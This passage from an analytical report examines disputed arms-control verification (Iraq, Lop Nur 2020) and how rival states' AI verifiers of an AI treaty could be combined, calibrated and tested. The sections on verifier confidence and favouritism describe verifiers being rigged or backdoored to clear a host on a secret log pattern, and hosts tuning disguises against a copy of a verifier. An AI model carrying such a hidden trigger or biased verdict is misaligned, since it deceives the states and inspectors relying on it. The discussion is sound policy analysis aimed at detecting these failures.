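Governments had missed one Iraqi programme, so they were inclined to believe in another. On 8 November 2002, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, declaring Iraq in "material breach" of earlier disarmament resolutions and giving it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes and had to give inspectors immediate access everywhere. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. The Council warned of "serious consequences" but did not say what they would be, how strong the evidence had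 to be or who would judge it.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose staff knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a nuclear programme.

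The UN inspectors returned in late November and found no stockpiles. On 6 March 2003 they completed "Unresolved Disarmament Issues", a working document listing weapons and materials that Iraq had once possessed, or might have produced, and could not account for. They thought, for example, that about 10,000 litres of anthrax might still exist. Blix had warned the Council not to conclude that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he could not rule out that they did. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years.

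The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Their Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for more than a year. It found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and in 2004 it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical weapons that year. Iraq had done much of the destruction secretly and kept poor records of it. Iraqi scientists questioned after the invasion said they had poured away anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to admit it.

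Iraq had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and its declarations were incomplete, so the Council could defend its finding of a breach. The mistake was to treat unresolved questions as proof of hidden weapons, and then to choose a response that only hidden weapons could have justified.

About 4,500 American military personnel died in the Iraq war, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the fighting and the violence that followed. The false accusation also made later accusations harder to act on. In August 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the British parliament voted against joining strikes on Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

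Waiting would have done much less harm than invading. With inspectors in the country, Iraq could not easily have expanded a secret programme in the few months that Blix wanted, and the governments could still have invaded afterwards. They argued that they had to hurry because troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely and Iraq cooperated only under the threat of force. Both points have some weight, but neither comes close to justifying a war on the evidence the governments had.

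### Lop Nur, 2020

Nobody yet knows whether the latest American charge, that China conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, is correct. The charge goes further than Washington's earlier claims. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that in 2019 the State Department thought China had probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not conclude that China had broken the test ban.

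Robert Floyd first replied for the test ban organisation, the CTBTO (2026), on 6 February. He reported no sign of a nuclear test and said that the organisation's network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Eleven days later, in a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at the time in question, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

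His first answer suggested a finding of "compliant", but his second shows that "unresolved" would be more accurate. The second also raises a question about the American account. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw called the event a single explosion, but the coordinates in Floyd's statement show two events about 60 km apart. Locations estimated from such weak signals are imprecise, and one of the two events could still have been a test.

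NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also detected a signal from the region. Its head of verification, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station. He could not rule out a natural cause.

Dando thought a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. The explosion could have been larger if China muffled it in a big underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that a cavity can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock and up to 70 in salt. A signal that looks like 20 tonnes could therefore come from an explosion of 400 to 800 tonnes in rock, or up to 1,400 tonnes in salt.

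The type of rock therefore matters, and experts describe it differently. Liang points out that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that the site is built into a salt lake and suits this kind of concealment. They compared a satellite image of one tunnel area taken in March 2020 with one taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They accept that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

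Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the monitoring network's records for weak events by comparing faint signals with those of known earthquakes and explosions nearby. This method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. In three days of records, he found 30 small events in the region, while the network's official bulletin listed only one, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 occurred during the day, which suggests mining. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and no analyst had reviewed these automatic results.

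Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether Washington had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. If it does, the case may be much stronger than the public evidence suggests. That evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not prove that there was a nuclear one.

An inspection might have settled the matter, but the test ban treaty's inspection rules apply only once the treaty is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, considers the dispute hard to resolve objectively after so much time without an inspection. The radioactive gases that inspectors would look for first have since decayed, though inspectors might still find a cavity or longer-lived debris. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the Chinese, Russian and American test sites.

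The United States is also trying to improve its own detection of nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026 it set off a chemical explosion underground to learn how to recognise small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The Semipalatinsk dispute shows why such results should be checked in another country's rock before they are applied there.

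The harm from an error will depend on the response. Trump has said that the United States will resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. Some experts told Brumfiel that China would learn far more from each new test, because it has conducted only 45 while the United States has conducted more than a thousand. If they are right, resuming tests could hurt the United States even if the accusation is true. In that case, M in the earlier formula, the added harm from not resuming tests, would be negative.

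### Why the outcomes give no error rate

| Case | Verdict at the time | What settled it | Outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely violation", 1984–90 | Yield measurement on site, 1988 | Probably a false accusation | A mistaken charge on record for six years |
| Yellow rain | Violation, from 1981 | Pollen studies and failed retests; not fully settled | Probably a false accusation | Lost credibility |
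| Krasnoyarsk radar | "Almost certainly" a violation, 1984 | Soviet admission, 1989 | Correct | Risk to larger arms reductions |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | Suspected weapons leak, from 1980 | Russian admission, 1992; map of victims, 1994 | Correct | Violation went unpunished |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared material in order | Inspections after the war | Missed violation | A weapons programme that only a war exposed |
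| Iraq, 2002–03 | Hidden weapons | Search after the invasion | False on stockpiles, correct on missiles and disclosure | The Iraq war |
| China, 2020 | Nuclear test, alleged in 2026 | Nothing yet | Open | Not yet known |

Of the five accusations with a known or probable outcome, two were correct and three were wrong, or probably wrong, on the main charge. These cases do not establish that 60 per cent of disputed findings are false, because adding North Korea in 1993, where the finding has held up well, would lower the figure to 50 per cent. The United States made or led all five accusations, so they are also weak evidence of how often other accusers are wrong.

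The cases are on the list because they are famous, and people remember disastrous mistakes more readily than correct findings that led to quiet fixes. For example, Ford recounts that American officials recorded in 1988 that the Soviet Union had corrected some problems under the INF Treaty without admitting a violation. Few people remember such cases, and without an admission, it is hard to judge whether the finding was right.

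Missed violations are even harder to count. If five other states had hidden programmes as well as Iraq did and had not lost a war, the table would look the same. Disputes also tend to be settled when the accused government opens up, falls or suffers a defeat. Gorbachev let the Americans into Semipalatinsk and Yeltsin told the truth about Sverdlovsk, while the disputes over Iraq were settled only after two wars. A secretive government that stays in power may never appear in the table as either guilty or innocent.

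Past cases still show that a council should not presume a state is guilty because it is under suspicion, or treat a clean inspection record as proof of compliance. Iraq was widely suspected in 2002 of running weapons programs that it had in fact ended, and in 1990 it had a clean inspection record while it was secretly pursuing nuclear weapons.

### Evidence from a different instrument

New measurements did more to resolve these disputes than further argument over the old ones. Six agencies disagreed about the bias in the seismic data, and the cable at Semipalatinsk helped because the rock that distorted the seismic readings did not affect its measurements. In the yellow rain case, botanists examined pollen, which the first toxin tests were not designed to detect. At Sverdlovsk, the map of victims relied on wind records and home addresses, which did not depend on the Soviet account of tainted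 meat.

Independence from the accuser matters too. In early 2003 the UN inspectors, who could visit suspected sites, were closer to the truth than the governments preparing to invade. But independent inspectors had been badly wrong about Iraq before 1991, because their measurements, though accurate, covered only what Iraq chose to declare. At Krasnoyarsk, more measurement was unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides knew where the radar was and disagreed about its purpose.

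A verifier's record in one dispute was a poor guide to the next. The CIA was right about Soviet tests and wrong about Iraq. Meselson was probably right about yellow rain and at first wrong about Sverdlovsk. The Energy Department was right about both the Soviet tests and Iraq's aluminium tubes, which may reflect its technical knowledge, but two cases are too few to tell.

The two superpowers could have measured the bias at Semipalatinsk in 1974, before there were any accusations. They provided for this only in 1990, when the treaty entered into force with a new protocol that let each side take its own measurements at the other's larger tests. An AI treaty could copy the idea by having each host run a known job on its machines while inspectors read the power meters. The inspectors would then know how much electricity the data centre uses for a given amount of work, instead of assuming that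 it behaves like one of their own.

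## Applying a threshold to rival states' AI verifiers

Measuring a data centre's normal electricity use in advance would give AI verifiers better evidence. But two verifiers could still reach opposite verdicts, and each would belong to a government with a stake in the answer. The claims below about such verifiers are still proposals or inferences.

Two proposals come close to this arrangement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report little more than whether it complies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. Under the treaty, the United States and China would separately assess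 compliance using the same declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Either could use AI to do so.

### Three ways to combine two verdicts

Suppose again that each verifier catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases, and that their errors are independent. If the council acts whenever either verifier flags a case, it misses a violation only when both verifiers do, so it catches 99 per cent of violations but accuses 9.75 per cent of compliant hosts. If it acts only when both flag the case, it catches 81 per cent of violations and accuses 0.25 per cent of compliant hosts.

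Under a two-step rule, the council investigates after one flag and penalises after two. If only one verifier flags a violation, the council sends inspectors, whose report can supply the second flag. If the inspectors are as accurate as the verifiers and err independently, the council penalises 97.2 per cent of violations and wrongly penalises 0.725 per cent of compliant hosts.

| Rule | Violations caught | Compliant cases accused | Expected false accusations in 100 compliant checks | Chance of at least one |
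|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either flags | 99% | 9.75% | 9.75 | Almost 100% |
| Act only if both flag | 81% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Investigate on one, penalise on two | 97.2% | 0.725% | 0.725 | 52% |

If the two verifiers shared all their errors, they would never disagree, and every rule would catch 90 per cent of violations and accuse 5 per cent of compliant hosts. If they shared only some errors, each figure would fall between that result and the one in the table, so requiring both to flag a violation would protect compliant hosts much less than it seems to.

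The two-step rule also leads to inspections of compliant sites in 9.5 of every 100 checks. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a country had 50 data centres and the verifiers checked each of them monthly, false alarms alone would trigger 57 inspections a year. Inspections would stay within the limit only if each verifier wrongly flagged no more than about 1.7 per cent of compliant cases.

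A government could also rig its verifier. The next table shows the percentage of violations caught, followed by the percentage of compliant hosts accused.

| Rule | Both verifiers honest | Host's verifier never flags the host | Accuser's verifier always flags the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either flags | 99 / 9.75 | 90 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Act only if both flag | 81 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 5 |
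| Investigate on one, penalise on two | 97.2 / 0.725 | 81 / 0.25 | 99 / 9.75 |

The two-step rule is the only one of the three that neither government can defeat by rigging its own system. If both governments rig their systems, every check leads to an inspection and the outcome depends on the inspectors, who catch 90 per cent of violations and accuse 5 per cent of compliant hosts. The rule works only if the inspectors are neutral and the host lets them in.

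### What a verifier's stated confidence is worth

An AI verifier could report a probability instead of a yes or no. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the probability. Baker and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer reveals the least about the host's secrets, because it contains only one bit of information, but a percentage rounded to a whole number contains less than seven bits, which is far too little to leak a model or its code.

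The council could compare the reported probability with its action threshold, but only if the verifier is well calibrated. When a calibrated verifier reports 90 per cent, it is right about 90 per cent of the time.

Tests of language models on exam questions give some indirect evidence about calibration. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested several models on very hard academic questions and recorded the confidence they stated in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3 per cent right, with a calibration error of about 90 percentage points, so it stated near-certainty in answers that were almost always wrong. Newer models score much better, but a higher score does not guarantee better calibration.

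Easier questions have given very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found an average calibration error of less than one percentage point on a set of multiple-choice questions. The error rose to about seven points after further training to make the model more useful as an assistant. A verifier could therefore be well calibrated on routine cases but badly overconfident on the difficult ones that states dispute, and an update could unintentionally change its calibration.

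The reported probability also depends on how common violations were in the verifier's test cases. Suppose half of them were violations, and the verifier was right nine times out of ten when it reported a 90 per cent probability of violation. If only 5 per cent of real cases are violations, the same evidence gives a probability of about 32 per cent. Verifiers should therefore report a likelihood ratio, which here is nine to one, and leave the council to apply its own prior.

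Testing a verifier's stated confidence on real disputes would take too long. If a verifier reported 90 per cent confidence in 20 cases and was right in 18, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Narrowing that range to three points either way would take almost 400 cases. The earlier record of arms control disputes has only five accusations with a known or probable outcome.

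Engineers could instead create test cases by running jobs that both governments have agreed on and recording the results. This is a good way to look for shared errors. In 1,000 compliant cases, two verifiers with independent errors would each wrongly flag about 50, with only two or three flagged by both. If both flagged the same 25, the council would know that a second flag adds much less evidence than it appears to.

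There is reason to expect rival states' verifiers to share some errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two governments that build their verifiers separately might still train them on similar text.

Tests with staged violations are less reliable because a state that wants to cheat will try to make its real violation look different from the staged ones. With a copy of its rival's verifier, it could try disguises until one was rated "compliant". The accuser therefore has a reason to keep its verifier secret, while the host wants to examine it for bias. As a compromise, each government could deposit a sealed copy of its verifier with a third party, which would test it and confirm that nobody had changed it before a dispute.

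The third party could also test for favouritism by giving each verifier the same evidence twice, once labelled as the host's and once as the rival's. A change in the verdict would expose crude rigging, but the test could miss a verifier whose builders had trained it to clear the host whenever a secret pattern appeared in the logs.

### What mistakes would cost

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). By their figures, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 of these operations a second at its peak. If the chips work at half that speed, a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach the limit in just over two days. The largest group of chips the draft would leave unmonitored, equivalent to 16 H100s, would need about four years.

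The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the council calls an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. A large data centre could therefore exceed the limit before its government had to answer.

A training run that has only just crossed the limit is unlikely to be catastrophic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained its R1 model with about four times as much computing as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Missing a violation could therefore do little harm in the first few days but much more if the run continues for months, which leaves some time to inspect.

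Many AI companies hope to automate AI research, but how quickly full automation would lead to superintelligence is disputed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that most projections put the gap at months to years. The paper is a reply to David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty and argues that the gap could be only days or weeks. If he is right, even the two-step rule may be too slow.

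A host that restarts its chips after a pause still cannot recover the lost time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By that estimate, a 30-day pause imposed only on American companies would use up about a sixth of their lead. Switching off a data centre would also interrupt any lawful services running there.

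Inspectors may be able to impose a less disruptive pause by slowing the connections between chips and leaving the chips on, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such limits especially promising because they would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code.

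In the earlier example, a pause that did 5 units of harm to a compliant host and averted 60 units was justified if the probability of a violation was above about 8 per cent. If slowing the connections did only 1 unit of harm and still averted 60, the threshold would be below 2 per cent. The council could then act on a split verdict, with its 9 per cent chance of a violation, without worrying much about small errors in the prior.

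Sabotaging a compliant data centre would have far worse consequences. The host might retaliate against the accuser's data centres, leave the treaty or protect its own projects so well that rivals could no longer disrupt them quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes.

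### The case for acting on suspicion

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could threaten the survival of every rival, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to threaten any project that seems close to it with anything from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and bombing. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

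This argument has some force. If missing one violation could permanently end a state's independence, the state cannot count on correcting the mistake later, so it has good reason to act on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

Taken literally, however, this rule can justify acting on almost no evidence. If a state thinks a missed violation would be 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful attack, its action threshold is 0.1 per cent. With the hypothetical verifiers and a 5 per cent prior probability of a violation, a single "compliant" verdict still leaves a 0.55 per cent chance of one. That exceeds the threshold, so the state would attack despite its own verifier's verdict.

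The danger of a false alarm grows with the number of states that might act. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM a project faces disruption whenever a rival perceives it as an imminent threat. If five rivals each used a verifier with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and the verifiers' errors were independent, at least one would flag a compliant project about 23 per cent of the time.

A figure like 1,000 is also hard to defend. The harm from a missed violation should include only what an attack would prevent, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's progress. Most violations would not lead to superintelligence. If an illegal run has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the expected harm from that outcome is a thousandth of the harm if it were certain. The harm from a wrongful attack, meanwhile, includes some chance of war between nuclear powers.

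Other critics doubt that states could see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers could tell when a competitor was approaching the critical point. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues have warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

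Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, with or without their proposal. They want states to discuss their red lines, escalate in steps and let each other verify their activities. This is a fair answer to critics who assume that rivals would otherwise leave each other alone, but it does not settle how likely a violation must be before a state may bomb a data centre.

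They also argue that red lines need not be precise, because some uncertainty about the response can deter a rival. Hans Blix had a similar reason for not telling Iraq how much obstruction he would tolerate. Governments that use AI verifiers can keep their cut-off secret, but they cannot avoid having one, because a system that returns either "violation" or "compliant" must switch between them at some point. The engineers who build the system will set that point if governments do not.

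### The MIRI draft treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make much of an accuser's case easier to prove. Under Article II, any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser would have to prove only that the development exceeded the limits without authorisation, not what the host intended. Article VII would require a host to power down its AI hardware if the treaty's technical body could not get enough assurance about how the host was using it, which puts the burden of proof on the host.

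The voting rules undo much of this. The draft gives the main decisions to an Executive Council that would at first consist of only the United States and China. Both must agree to any challenge inspection or finding of violation, and either can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to power down. The rules do not exclude the accused state from voting, so after a split verdict the host could block an inspection of its own data centre, just as it could if the council acted only on two flags.

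Article XII, by contrast, lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft does not define credible evidence or require anyone else to agree that it exists, so one government could act on its own verifier's flag.

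The draft therefore makes it harder to inspect a data centre than to bomb it, although an inspection based on a wrong suspicion does far less harm. Other provisions reduce the danger. The attack must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, should be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The Executive Council then reviews the attack, but it decides by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could block a finding of misuse.

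Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They think spelling out the threat strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit how states use force. These are reasonable grounds for having an article on force, but they don't justify leaving its standard of proof undefined. *Against racing to AGI* warns about military escalation under MAIM, and the warning applies equally to strikes under Article XII.

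Scher and colleagues also discuss the opposite worry, that the draft treaty is too lenient. Because it lets countries keep their AI chips, a government that decided to break the treaty might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give other states much longer to respond, but the world would lose the benefits of using them. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

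The treaty could let a flag from either government trigger an inspection without a vote, but require confirmation from inspectors who belong to neither side before a strike. This simple change would remove the worst of the mismatch. A government might still strike without confirmation in an emergency, but it would then clearly have broken the treaty.

### Whether an accused state could clear itself

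A host could try to prove its innocence by having inspectors repeat parts of a training run. Engineers regularly save the model's state during training. Inspectors could choose some of these saved points at random, load them onto hardware that both governments trust, and run the declared code on the declared data up to the next saved point. If the results matched, the host would have good evidence that it had described that part of the run correctly.

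The treaty could require the host to hand over a cryptographic hash of each file as it works, to stop it from inventing records afterwards. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the contents.

Exact matches can be hard to get. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it started from the left, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating the output of a finished model and suggest a fix for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. They conclude that exact repetition looks feasible.

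Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the data centre's computing. At half speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations a year, so a host could reach the draft treaty's limit by hiding 0.64 per cent of that work. Baker and colleagues warn that a small share of total computing could fall within the margin of error of instruments such as power meters.

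Random checks could detect a false declaration of that size. If the host had falsified 0.64 per cent of its records and every false record failed when inspectors re-ran it, about 470 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the host might prepare code and data that pass when inspectors re-run a small part of the job and still conceal something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

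In the data centre case, re-running the declared jobs could also show how much electricity they use. If that matched the meter readings, the host would have explained the excess. If compliant hosts pass the whole check 98 per cent of the time and violators pass it 20 per cent, a pass after a split verdict would reduce the probability of a violation from 9 to about 2 per cent.

The hardware may be the biggest obstacle. Both governments would have to trust it to give correct results and not leak the host's code or data. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Storage is a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording how people use a model would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running it, although some of those records might contain medical data or state secrets.

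None of this would help a state accused of running a hidden data centre.

### What a treaty clause would have to fix

Once a dispute begins, each government will favour whichever rule suits its own verifier. A clause on split verdicts should therefore settle these points in advance:

- which version of each verifier counts, who holds the sealed copy, and which updates require new tests
- what evidence both verifiers receive, including at least one source that does not depend on the same instruments
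- whether verifiers report a yes or no, a probability or a likelihood ratio, and who sets the prior
- the highest error rates allowed, the number of test cases needed to show them, and what happens to the verdicts of a system that fails
- how many flags each measure requires, and whether one of them must come from neutral inspectors
- who votes, and whether the accuser and the accused may take part
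- how many hours or days the host has to explain itself and admit inspectors, and what happens if it misses the deadline
- how long a pause can last, whether the host may keep running existing models during it, and who pays if the accusation proves false
- which records the host must keep, who controls the trusted hardware, how many random checks the inspectors make, and which accusations the host can answer by passing them
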